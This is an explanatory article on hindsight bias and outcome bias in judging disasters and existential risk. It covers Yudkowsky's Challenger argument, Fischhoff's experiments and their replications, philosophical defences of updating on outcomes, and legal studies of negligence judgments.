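# Cognitive biases in judging existential risk and the use of past disasters as evidence

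## What is the argument about hindsight, disasters and the price of caution?

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement. Many people make it in the same direction, so it does not average out as random errors do. Psychologists trace many biases to heuristics, mental shortcuts that quickly give a roughly right answer but go wrong in predictable ways. Some biases distort how people judge dangers to humanity as a whole, and in particular how they use past disasters to decide what to spend on preventing a future one.

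An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition along these lines in *Existential Risks* (2002), which classifies risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. In this scheme, an existential risk is global and terminal. Car theft and a fatal car crash are both personal risks, but the theft is endurable and the crash is terminal. Even a world war fought with conventional weapons counts as endurable, because humanity could eventually rebuild.

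Bostrom was also wary of experience as a guide. He argued that people's attitudes to risk come from long trial and error with dangerous animals, epidemics, earthquakes, industrial accidents and wars, all of which left survivors who could do better next time. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. Anyone judging precautions against one has to reason from other disasters, and so inherits whatever mistakes people make when they look back at those.

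Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, argued that one of these mistakes is to underestimate, in hindsight, what effective caution would have cost. He made the case in a short blog post, *Hindsight bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007), with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as the main example. A nearly identical passage appears in his longer survey, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

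### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

The argument compares judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. A foresight judgment is an estimate made without that knowledge. People who know the outcome tend to judge it more predictable than people who don't, and this tendency is called hindsight bias. In experiments, the people who don't know the outcome are the comparison group. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision maker knew at the time.

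Suppose a woman reads a forecast that gives a 10 percent chance of rain, leaves her umbrella at home and gets soaked. Her brother shows hindsight bias when he says that anyone could have seen it coming and wrongly insists that the chance must have been closer to 50 percent. Her friend shows outcome bias when he accepts the 10 percent figure and agrees that she had nothing else to go on, but still calls her decision stupid because she got wet.

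Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, made the same distinction. Knowing an outcome can change how people judge a decision indirectly, by changing how probable the outcome seems to have been, or directly, with the probability held fixed. They used the term "outcome bias" only for the direct effect, and noted that the two effects could combine in ordinary life. *Investigators are human too* (2025), a study of how people judge incidents in healthcare, adds that people showing hindsight bias deny that the outcome influenced their judgement at all. In the earlier example, the brother sincerely believes that he is describing the morning sky, while the friend may well admit that the soaking is the reason for the judgement.

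Outcomes can still be fair evidence of whether a decision was good. Someone who knows only that a decision ended badly may reasonably suspect that it was a bad one, and Baron and Hershey give space-shuttle accidents as their example. People can also learn about probabilities from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, much as they can learn something about the share of red cards in an unfamiliar pack by drawing from it. The bias occurs when the judge already knows everything the decision maker knew and still lets the outcome affect the judgment.

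The foresight standard also applies to dangers that never materialize. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because a risk depends on what people have reason to believe when they act.

### The Challenger example and the five premises

According to NASA's *The Challenger STS-51L Accident*, the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission on the accident traced it to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster, where rubber O-rings failed to hold back hot gas. The temperature at launch was 36°F (about 2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch, and a cold O-ring regains its shape too slowly to seal a gap as it opens. The commission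 blamed a faulty design that was unacceptably sensitive to several factors, including temperature.

Yudkowsky accepts that there were warning signs about the O-rings, but argues that nobody could have known beforehand to pick them out, so prevention would have meant attending to "every warning sign which seemed as severe as the O-ring problem". Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, already makes this argument and stops there, as does the printed chapter. The blog post adds that it could have been done, but only through a general policy much more expensive than just fixing the O-rings. This addition turns a remark about how hard it is to spot the right warning into a claim about cost.

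Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Once people know an outcome, they judge it to have been more predictable than it was.
2. They therefore picture prevention as one cheap fix, aimed at the fault that turned out to matter.
3. Before the disaster, the fatal warning stood among many others that looked just as serious.
4. Real prevention would therefore have required a general policy of caution, meaning a rule of acting on every warning that looks equally serious beforehand, and such a policy costs far more than the single fix.
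5. The same holds for risks to humanity.

Premise 1 is a claim about psychology that psychologists have tested in experiments since the 1970s. Premise 2 needs separate support, because a person could overrate how predictable an accident was and still have a sound idea of what a safety programme costs. Yudkowsky's post supports this step mainly with an anecdote. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US aviation regulator banned box-cutters from aircraft, as if the failure to take that one precaution had been the problem. Yudkowsky calls this learning an overly specific lesson, in which people notice the particular fix but miss the general policy.

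Nassim Taleb, a writer on rare and extreme events, uses the same attacks as an example in the *Prologue to The Black Swan*. He argues that if the risk had been reasonably conceivable on 10 September, the attacks would not have happened, because aeroplanes would have had locked bulletproof doors. On this view, the main obstacle to prevention was a failure of imagination. If premise 3 is right, imagining the attacks would not have been enough, because officials would still have had to rank them against every other risk they could imagine.

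Premise 3 is a claim about the record of a particular disaster, so it can be true of one and false of another. Commenters on the blog post raised this problem. Yudkowsky had supposed that the intelligence agencies held minor warnings of an al Qaeda plot alongside minor warnings of mafia activity, nuclear material for sale and an invasion from Mars. One commenter, Andrew, doubted that there had been credible warnings about Mars, wanted the agencies to pursue the rest anyway, and asked whether hindsight is sometimes valid. Another, David Balan, thought there was evidence that counterterrorism officials had worried about something much like the actual attack and that their superiors had ignored them. Yudkowsky replied by asking which other fifty things those officials were actively worried about. That is the right question, but his argument depends on those fifty things having existed. Neither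 the post nor the chapter gives a count for the attacks or for Challenger, although the accident record makes one possible for Challenger.

How much premise 4 matters depends on that count. Suppose fifty warnings look equally serious and each costs $2 million to resolve. Someone who knows the outcome sees a disaster that $2 million would have prevented, but someone without that knowledge would have had to spend $100 million to resolve all fifty warnings. If only three warnings looked that serious, the total would be $6 million and hindsight would not be very misleading. The multiplication also assumes that each warning needs its own expensive remedy, but one inexpensive measure might cover many of them.

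Premise 5 is an analogy that Yudkowsky draws near the end of the chapter, where he lists possible reasons why so few people work on existential risks. One is that people overestimate how predictable the past was, and so underestimate how surprising the future will be. Another is that they may not realise how hard it is to prepare for emergencies without hindsight. A comment under the blog post suggests what a general policy would have to cover besides terrorism, including an unpaid officer launching a Russian missile, runaway warming, a home biologist making superviruses, asteroids and unfriendly AI. The Challenger case has since become a standard example in writing on AI as well, recently in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026).

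But a shuttle is one machine with a known set of parts, and its engineers wrote their worries down, while humanity has no comparable list of dangers. That could strengthen the argument, since a policy against unlisted dangers would have to be even broader. It could also weaken the argument, because without a common scale nobody can say which warnings look equally serious, and the rule in premise 4 then has no definite set of warnings to apply to.

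### Why a high price does not settle the matter

The five premises explain why caution costs more than it seems to afterwards, but they don't show that it isn't worth the money. That also depends on the expected loss without it, which in the simplest case is the chance that at least one of the warnings is fatal, multiplied by the loss if it is. In the invented example, suppose that acting on all fifty warnings removes the danger completely and that a disaster would cost $3 billion. If the chance of a fatal fault is 5 percent, the expected loss is $150 million and the $100 million policy is worth its price, but if the chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is $60 million and it is not. The argument about hindsight doesn't establish which probability is right. With human extinction as the loss, a very expensive policy could be worthwhile even at a low probability, and most of the dispute would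 then be about that probability.

Yudkowsky's remarks on this subject differ in emphasis. In the post, Yudkowsky wrote of following up every equally serious warning that "It could have been done", but in the comments called it "prohibitively expensive", which is a stronger claim. Yet Yudkowsky also approved of the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, for trying to describe a general policy that would have prevented all problems of the same apparent level, when Feynman could easily have asked why nobody had fixed the O-rings. In the chapter, by contrast, Yudkowsky warns that if merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, no scientist would ever make such a suggestion again, and that this would be worse.

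The argument also cannot establish that any particular danger is real. According to the chapter, anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error should first look for the opponent's factual errors, and if there are none, the psychology hardly matters. A person who dismisses the danger of an asteroid strike may be biased and still be correct, so estimating that risk requires astronomy and the historical record.

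### Cheap, unnecessary and overpriced

Yudkowsky's argument is easily confused with two other complaints about how people value prevention. All three concern mistakes in judging prevention, but people make these mistakes at different times and for different reasons.

In the Challenger passage, Yudkowsky claims that people underestimate the cost of prevention after a disaster. If he is right, they then demand the wrong kind of safety, although people who think safety is cheap might be expected to demand more of it. They blame the people in charge for missing something obvious, pay for the narrow fix, and expect the next danger to be as plain as the last one now seems. Broad preparation then gets little money because nobody thinks it necessary.

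Prevention looks unnecessary once a disaster has been avoided. Yudkowsky takes this point from Taleb, who observed that the cost of a precaution is easy to add up, but it is hard to tell whether the precaution worked or merely coincided with a quiet period. Other writers describe a preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention leaves little visible harm, so both the danger and the spending look exaggerated afterwards. Hindsight may play a part, but the Challenger argument does not apply because there is no fatal fault to look back on.

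Prevention can also seem too expensive before a disaster happens. In the chapter's example, people refuse flood insurance even when subsidies bring it far below an actuarially fair price, which is the average amount the insurer can expect to pay out. They know the premium but seem to underestimate the danger. Yudkowsky's explanation, borrowed from Robert Kates's work on how people on flood plains perceive the hazard, is that they treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. The chapter extends this to extinction, whose risk people may underestimate because no one has experienced it. This error doesn't depend on knowing an outcome, so it could persist in people with no hindsight bias.

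The same person can make all three mistakes. They might call officials negligent for missing what now looks like a trivial fix before the last disaster, dismiss last year's flood defences as a waste because the river stayed low, and call next year's insurance a swindle.

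## How strong is hindsight bias, and is it always a mistake?

Historians complained about hindsight long before psychologists measured it. Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, quoted several of them, including Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor that signals are clear after the event and obscure before it. Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for the impression that whatever happened had been more or less bound to happen. He ran three experiments to find out how strong this impression is and whether people notice it in themselves.

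### The Gurkha experiments

Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage included evidence favoring each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids, while the older British commanders knew only how to fight on the plains. The passage left out the result. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, and a stalemate with one.

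One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the passage plus a sentence presenting one of the four outcomes as true, with a different outcome for each group. The British had won, so three of these groups unknowingly read a false ending. Everyone then divided 100 percent among the four outcomes "in the light of the information appearing in the passage" and rated how relevant each detail was.

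In Experiment 2, Fischhoff also gave new readers an ending, but asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. The table gives the average probability, in percent, for each ending.

| Ending | Experiment 1: comparison group | Experiment 1: readers of this ending | Experiment 2: comparison group | Experiment 2: readers of this ending who tried to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
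| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Stalemate, settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 21.2 |

In Experiment 1, every ending looked more probable to the people who believed it had happened. Fischhoff repeated the procedure with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases. All 24 comparisons showed the same effect, with an average rise of 10.8 percentage points. Believing that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which would take a 10 percent outcome to about 18 percent. Only 2.1 percent of those who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100 percent.

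The effect on the odds was largest for outcomes that had looked least likely, but this may not mean that it is largest for disasters. Some of the pattern could be noise, because a comparison group that happened to guess low would by itself produce a large ratio. The least likely outcome in the study also started at 6.3 percent, and many catastrophes start far lower.

The relevance ratings bear more directly on the Challenger argument. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers given no ending rated this detail's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.78 among readers who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. So believing an ending changes which facts seem to have mattered, much as an O-ring memo stands out from other memos once the shuttle has exploded. The readers in Experiment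 2 showed the same pattern, and apparently thought they would have picked out the right details without being told the ending.

Trying to ignore the ending helped little on average. Across all four stories in Experiment 2, readers still rated the ending they had been given 9.2 points more likely than the comparison group did. In Experiment 3, Fischhoff asked people to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the ending, and their ratings were 8.7 points too high. In Experiment 2, however, knowing the ending of the Gurkha story raised its rating by only about one point on average across the four possible endings, compared with thirteen or fourteen points for the therapy cases. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error.

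Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that people combine an outcome with everything else they know about an event as soon as they hear it, so they keep no separate record of what they thought before. He also suggested that people may reason backwards from the outcome, like someone who solves a maze from the exit and doesn't notice where a person starting at the entrance could have got lost.

Yudkowsky credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), but that paper reports a different study. Fischhoff summarises it in his own paper, and Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) distinguish the two in their overview of the field, *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after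 the trips, they asked the same people to recall their forecasts. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

The slip doesn't harm Yudkowsky's argument, since both studies found a shift, but the two methods test different things. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, call the Nixon method the memory design and the Gurkha method the hypothetical design. In the memory design, the researcher checks a person's recollection against their written forecast. In the hypothetical design, nobody has made a forecast, so the researcher compares estimates from different people. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, likewise distinguish between distorted memory, beliefs about how likely an event objectively was, and beliefs about one's own ability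 to predict it. Someone who reads about Challenger decades later has no forecast of their own to misremember, so the hypothetical design is the closer match.

### The size of the effect

Psychologists use standardised effect sizes to compare studies that use different scales. One of these, r, is a correlation, which here would be 0 if knowing the outcome had no connection with people's judgments and 1 if it determined them completely. Another, d, is the difference between two groups' average judgments divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much judgments vary within a group.

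Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an r of .17, which they called small. Knowing the outcome therefore accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in judgments. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a d of .39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .36 to .42. The two results are similar, since an r of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35 when the groups are of equal size. If judgments follow a bell curve, a d of .39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of the people who don't, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

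In both analyses, almanac questions, which ask for facts anyone could look up, produced larger effects than other material. In the 2004 analysis, real events and case histories gave smaller effects than almanac questions, and good or bad outcomes gave smaller effects than neutral ones. A shuttle accident is a real event with a very bad outcome, so the overall average may overstate the bias in judgments of one. But studies that tried to reduce the bias didn't get smaller effects than the rest. Blank, Musch and Pohl are a little more hopeful about later techniques that make people reason through alternative outcomes, but they add that a sizable reduction usually takes great effort.

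Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that hindsight bias was not equally strong for events that had occurred and events that had not. They took this as a sign that the bias comes mainly from how people process information, not from what they would like to be true. Presumably they reasoned that a person who only wants to look clever would gain as much from having foreseen that an event would not happen as from having foreseen that it would.

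In the 1991 analysis, the share of people who might decide differently because of hindsight bias ranged from zero to a maximum of between 7 and 27 percent, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. A shift of that size could swing a close vote on a safety budget, but it would not change most people's decisions.

### Replications that disagree

Averages over old studies can mislead if researchers tended to publish their successes, and 83 of the 95 studies in the 2004 analysis were published. New attempts to repeat the original experiment are a useful check, and they have produced different results.

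Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2 with 890 people and found a d of 0.60, well above the meta-analytic average. They found a d of 0.40 in a second study, which used 608 people to repeat an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. People in that experiment were told a result and then made judgments about the future, so it is weaker evidence of how people judge the past.

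Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated Experiment 2 in Brazil with 431 people and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. An exploratory analysis combining all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. The reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a misprint. Taken at face value, it is consistent with a small effect but not with one of 0.60.

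Pinto (2024), in *Replication and extension of Fischhoff (1975)*, also found no significant difference. This could well be the same project as the Brazilian team's, because both added measures of depressive symptoms to the experiment and the main result is worded almost identically in the two reports. It would therefore be unsafe to count them as two failed replications against one successful one.

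Chance explains at most part of the disagreement. If the 431 Brazilians were divided evenly into five groups, each comparison was between two groups of about 86 people. A comparison of that size would miss a true effect of 0.39 more than a quarter of the time, but would miss one of 0.60 only about one time in forty. So the Brazilian result is compatible with the meta-analyses' average of 0.39 but hard to reconcile with the 0.60 from Chen and colleagues.

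Culture might explain the result, but the evidence is mixed. *Hindsight Bias Around the World* reports that one study with the hypothetical design found more hindsight bias among Koreans than among North Americans, while another found marginally less among Japanese than among Canadians. The stories' neutral outcomes don't help explain the result, because neutral outcomes went with larger effects in the 2004 analysis.

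The material itself looks like a better explanation for the differing results. Fischhoff's Experiment 2 found almost no effect for one story and an effect of about fourteen points for another, with the same students and instructions. An effect that depends so much on the story could easily change with translation or with how much readers know about the subject. Weighting the two main replications by number of participants gives an average d of about 0.44. This estimate is crude because the teams combined their comparisons in different ways, but it is close to the 2004 average. These results suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest on average, and that nobody can say in advance how strong it will be for a particular event.

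### Hindsight as a by-product of learning

One line of research treats hindsight bias as a side effect of usefully updating one's knowledge. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated the populations of countries. As expected, people who later learned a country's true population remembered their own estimate as closer to it than it had been. Their memories also shifted toward the true population when they learned only the populations of other countries. Their estimates for countries they had not yet judged improved as well.

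Learning one country's population changed what people remembered guessing about another, which shouldn't happen if the true answer just overwrote the old estimate in memory. The result makes sense if people don't store most of their estimates and instead work out again what they must have said, using their newly improved knowledge. Kreis and colleagues tested this idea on 300 participants using the sugar content of foods, where people are more familiar with both the subject and the range of plausible numbers than they are with country populations.

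The learning account makes the bias look less like stupidity, but the recollection is still wrong. People can learn more about the world while losing sight of how ignorant they used to be, which matters when they decide how much to prepare for surprises. Fischhoff worried that people who underestimate past surprises will see little reason to change the rules they use to predict. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the original paper, describes the extreme case as a "surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". The evidence for the learning account also comes from quantities such as populations, where one answer helps people estimate the next, and a single war or explosion offers much less to learn from.

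### When the shift is reasonable

Some philosophers and lawyers go further and argue that the shift need not be a mistake. Fischhoff himself acknowledged that someone who already knew of four wars just like the Gurkha one, two of them Gurkha victories, could properly raise a 50 percent estimate after hearing of another Gurkha victory. He also admitted that there is no agreed way to say what probability a unique event really had. But he still thought that people mostly impose inevitability on the evidence rather than infer it from the evidence.

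The philosopher Brian Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that raising one's estimate in hindsight is often rational, for two independent reasons. The first is that outsiders seldom have all the evidence that the people on the spot had. A long-serving railway employee, for example, has seen and heard things that no briefing document can convey. If evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a derailment is a reason to think that some of what the employee knew pointed towards one.

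Hedden's other reason, which applies even to someone who has all the original evidence, is that it is often hard to tell how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. In his example, a person analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer can't remember how to write one step of the calculation. One version gives a 0.999 probability of cancer after exposure, and the other gives 0.001. If someone who was exposed then gets the cancer, the analyst should become more confident that the original data supported the 0.999 answer.

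The same reasoning works for an accident. Suppose a woman reads that engineers had test data before a launch, but cannot tell whether the data justified a 30 percent estimate of failure or a 2 percent estimate, and finds the two equally plausible. Her best estimate of the justified probability is the average, 16 percent. Then she learns that the rocket failed. If such data are a fair guide to what happens, failure was fifteen times as likely on the 30 percent reading as on the 2 percent reading. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, her confidence in the 30 percent reading should go from 1/2 to 15/16. Her new estimate is

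(15/16 × 30%) + (1/16 × 2%) ≈ 28%.

Her estimate has risen by 12 points, slightly more than the average shift in Fischhoff's Experiment 1, and she has made no mistake. If the rocket had flown safely, the same rule would have lowered her estimate to just under 14 percent.

How far she should move depends on how unsure she was. In general, the reasonable rise equals the variance of the figures she considers possible (their average squared distance from the mean) divided by their mean. If she had been choosing between 20 percent and 12 percent, the accident would have raised her estimate only from 16 to 17 percent. If she had known that the data justified exactly 16 percent, it should not have changed her estimate at all. By the same formula, the jump from 34 to 57 percent for a British victory would be reasonable for a reader whose uncertainty about the probability the passage supported had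 a standard deviation of about 28 points. That is a lot of uncertainty, but perhaps not absurd for a 150-word passage with evidence for both sides.

Hedden considers an objection to the second reason. A perfectly rational person might always know what a body of evidence supports, just as she would always know what follows from a set of premises, so the outcome could teach her nothing about what the evidence supported. Hedden doubts this, because even a flawless reasoner may have grounds to suspect that she has made a mistake. He adds that even if the objection were right, it would do little to defend the usual view of hindsight bias, since people's only fault would be uncertainty about difficult questions of evidence, which everyone shares without embarrassment.

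Lawyers reached a similar point earlier, because courts constantly have to decide what a defendant should have foreseen. Chris Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argued that hindsight bias has a "rational twin" that much of the legal literature had overlooked. He agreed that it is irrational to use an outcome to judge what one would have thought oneself beforehand. But an outcome is legitimate evidence of what somebody else knew if that person was in a position to know the danger and is now unable or unwilling to tell all. The manufacturer of a product that injures someone usually fits that description. Lawyers still disagree, and Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, describes one side as worried about distortion by hindsight and the other as convinced that courts are updating properly.

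### Replies, and what would count as a bias

*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) responds directly to Hedden. It accepts his main insights but argues that psychologists often know them already, use them in their theories and design studies around them, so plenty of evidence for a real bias remains. Baron and Hershey, for example, took care to tell people what the decision maker had known. Sanchirico had also examined those experiments and was only partly satisfied, because readers of a medical case may suppose that the doctor noticed things about the patient that the description leaves out, however carefully the researchers list the statistics.

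In a blog post, *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst extends Hedden's argument to the case Sanchirico had conceded, a person's view of their own earlier opinion. Most people can't say exactly how confident they were about something. If they trust their own judgment at all, they think their confidence tended to be higher for things that turned out true. So when they learn that something was true, they should raise their estimate of how confident they had been. Dorst proves that someone who updates by Bayes' rule will do this exactly when the earlier probability and the truth have a positive covariance, meaning that they tend to go up and down together.

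Commenters on the post objected that a forecast is a number somebody gave on a certain day, and that later events can't change it. One compared it to an exam, where seeing the correct answers afterwards doesn't entitle anyone to say they "really" knew them. Dorst replied that the number is only an estimate of the opinion behind it and can be inaccurate.

Studies that ask people to recall their own forecasts, such as Fischhoff and Beyth's Nixon study, give fairly strong evidence that hindsight bias is a real error. Someone who has forgotten a hundred old forecasts can reasonably use what happened to reconstruct them. She should guess fairly high for the events that came true, because she probably did give those events higher probabilities. But if she does this well, her guesses for those events will on average match what she wrote down. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people's recollections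 were higher than their written forecasts for the events they believed had happened, which sound updating doesn't predict.

Experiment 1 is weaker evidence of a mistake than its fame suggests. Fischhoff asked readers how probable each outcome was in light of the passage, and Hedden allows people to consider the outcome when answering that kind of question. Fischhoff had assigned the endings at random, so they carried no information about the war, but readers believed them and could reasonably treat them as informative. Experiment 2 and its replications are somewhat better evidence, because people were told to set the ending aside. Dorst could still reply that people who are unsure what they would have said may use the ending as a clue.

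A study that uses the hypothetical design has to work out how large a shift would be reasonable and find a larger one to show a bias. Sanchirico sketched an experiment that would do this. The researcher fills one urn with 75 red and 25 black balls and another with the reverse, then picks one by tossing a coin. Members of a first group privately see one ball from the chosen urn. They should be 75 percent confident that the urn is mostly red if the ball is red, and 25 percent confident if it is black. A second group, which doesn't know the ball's colour, should estimate the first group's average confidence at 50 percent. The researcher then returns the ball and draws a red one in front of everybody.

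The second group now has to say what the first group believed before this public draw. The red ball makes the mostly red urn more likely, which raises the probability that the private ball was also red to 62.5 percent. The correct estimate of the first group's average confidence therefore rises from 50 to about 56 percent. If the second group says 56 percent, it has reasoned correctly, whereas an answer of 70 percent would show hindsight bias.

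A simpler way is to remove the uncertainty, for instance by telling people the exact odds and making clear that the decision maker knew no more than that. Any shift is then an error. Dorst cites some evidence that hindsight bias shrinks or disappears when people have clear objective probabilities. If that holds up, part of the shift in ordinary experiments reflects honest doubt about the evidence.

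Proving that people have hindsight bias would not be enough to show how we should respond to it. Sanchirico pointed out that people may also give outcomes too little weight in some judgments. The two errors would then partly cancel, and removing only the hindsight bias would make judgments worse. Hedden makes a similar point about proposals to hide outcomes from jurors, though he accepts that people who learn an outcome can adjust their judgments too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

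Yudkowsky's first premise is that people judge an event to have been more predictable than it was, so it holds only if they raise their estimates too far, not merely if they raise them. The woman in the rocket example would be right to say 28 percent and wrong to say 50. She also has less reason to change her estimate at all as she learns more about the evidence the engineers had. Once she has read their memos and test results, she has little left to guess about that evidence, and only doubt about what the documents supported could still justify a large change.

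## Does knowing the outcome change which precautions people think were justified?

When someone sues over an accident, the court judges the defendant's precautions already knowing the outcome. In US negligence law, a defendant who left out a precaution is liable only if a reasonable person would have taken it, given what the defendant should have known beforehand. Under a common test, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Hindsight can distort this test by making people overestimate P.

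### The drawbridge experiment

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The bridge had no operator in winter, when the river was usually frozen, but ice or a loose boat could lodge under it and cause a flood. A winter operator could raise the bridge in time to prevent this, but would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage. All the students heard that, by Hand's test, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

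One group of 25 heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. A second group of 26 heard almost the same evidence as a trial, in which the city had not hired the operator, a flood had come in the first winter, and a bakery was suing. These jurors had to judge the probability of a flood from what was known when the city made its decision. A third group of 25 heard the same trial with a warning about hindsight.

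At the hearing, 6 of the 25 students (24 percent) wanted the operator. At the trial, 15 of the 26 who heard no warning (57.7 percent) found the city liable for not having one, as did 14 of the 25 who heard the warning (56 percent).

The jurors also gave slightly higher probabilities. Kamin and Rachlinski report separate averages for people on each side of the decision, and combining them gives about 9 percent at the hearing and 13 percent at the trials. The 10 percent threshold lay between these averages, so a rise of about four percentage points accompanied a shift of more than thirty points in the verdicts. A modest hindsight effect can therefore change many decisions when estimates are near the threshold.

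It is less clear which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, which they call a foresight bias. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin 2016) also argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. But the testimony gives the hearing group some support. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years. If a flood requires such a level, its yearly chance is at most about 8 percent. Counting the year of the flood makes it 6 years in 61, still just under 10 percent. Sixty years is a short record, though, and other witnesses disagreed about how often boats broke loose.

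The students' estimates differed more between those who favoured the precaution and those who didn't than between the hearing and the trials. Those who favoured it gave an average of 15.9 percent at the hearing and 17.8 percent at the trials, while those who didn't gave 7.0 and 6.5 percent. Some students may have decided first whether the city was at fault and then chosen a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this explains the verdicts but concede that their data arguably cannot rule it out. If it happened, the flood may have affected the verdicts directly, which would be outcome bias.

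### When the odds are known

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students judged medical decisions, including a doctor's decision to perform a bypass on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died.

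Readers might still suspect that a doctor knew something more, so another experiment used bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. The bias remained, and a cautious choice also looked worse when the rejected gamble would have won. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man's choice of a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

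*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass story with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The effect of the ending on their evaluations was d = 1.10 when the doctor made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did, two to three times the average hindsight effect. Most participants said that outcomes should count, whereas seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said they should not. Some participants may have thought the question was about weighing possible outcomes in advance. Among the 44 who said outcomes should not count, the ending still had an effect of 0.64.

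Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, measured both effects with one story. A strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens for them. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Compared with readers of the first ending, readers of the second thought a flood had been more likely (d = 0.66), judged the farmer more negligent (d = 0.61), blamed her more (d = 0.70) and wanted a heavier punishment (d = 1.18). In a statistical analysis, judged probability and negligence accounted for nearly all of the effect on blame, but about two thirds of the effect on punishment came directly from the outcome.

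Kneer and Skoczen also tried to show that the shift in probability is an error by people's own standards. They showed 84 other people both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each, and about four in five rated the chance of a flood the same in both cases, to within five points. Kneer and Skoczen conclude that people don't think the outcome should matter. But a reader who sees the same facts lead to a flood in one case and no flood in the other has good reason to give both the same estimate, even if a single flood would have been fair evidence by itself. So the result doesn't rule out the reasonable updating that Hedden describes.

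### Judges and other professionals

Judges have more practice than students at setting aside what they are not supposed to consider. Early evidence on whether this protects them from hindsight bias was mixed, according to a review in Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Inside the Judicial Mind* tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five common illusions, and the review lists it among the studies in which hindsight affected judges. But in 2005 Wistrich and colleagues found that judges could ignore what a police search had found when deciding whether the police had grounds to search.

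Hastie and Viscusi's *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998) found that knowing the outcome affected judges less than it affected mock jurors. Richard Lempert replied that their claims were "either wrong or unsupported by the evidence".

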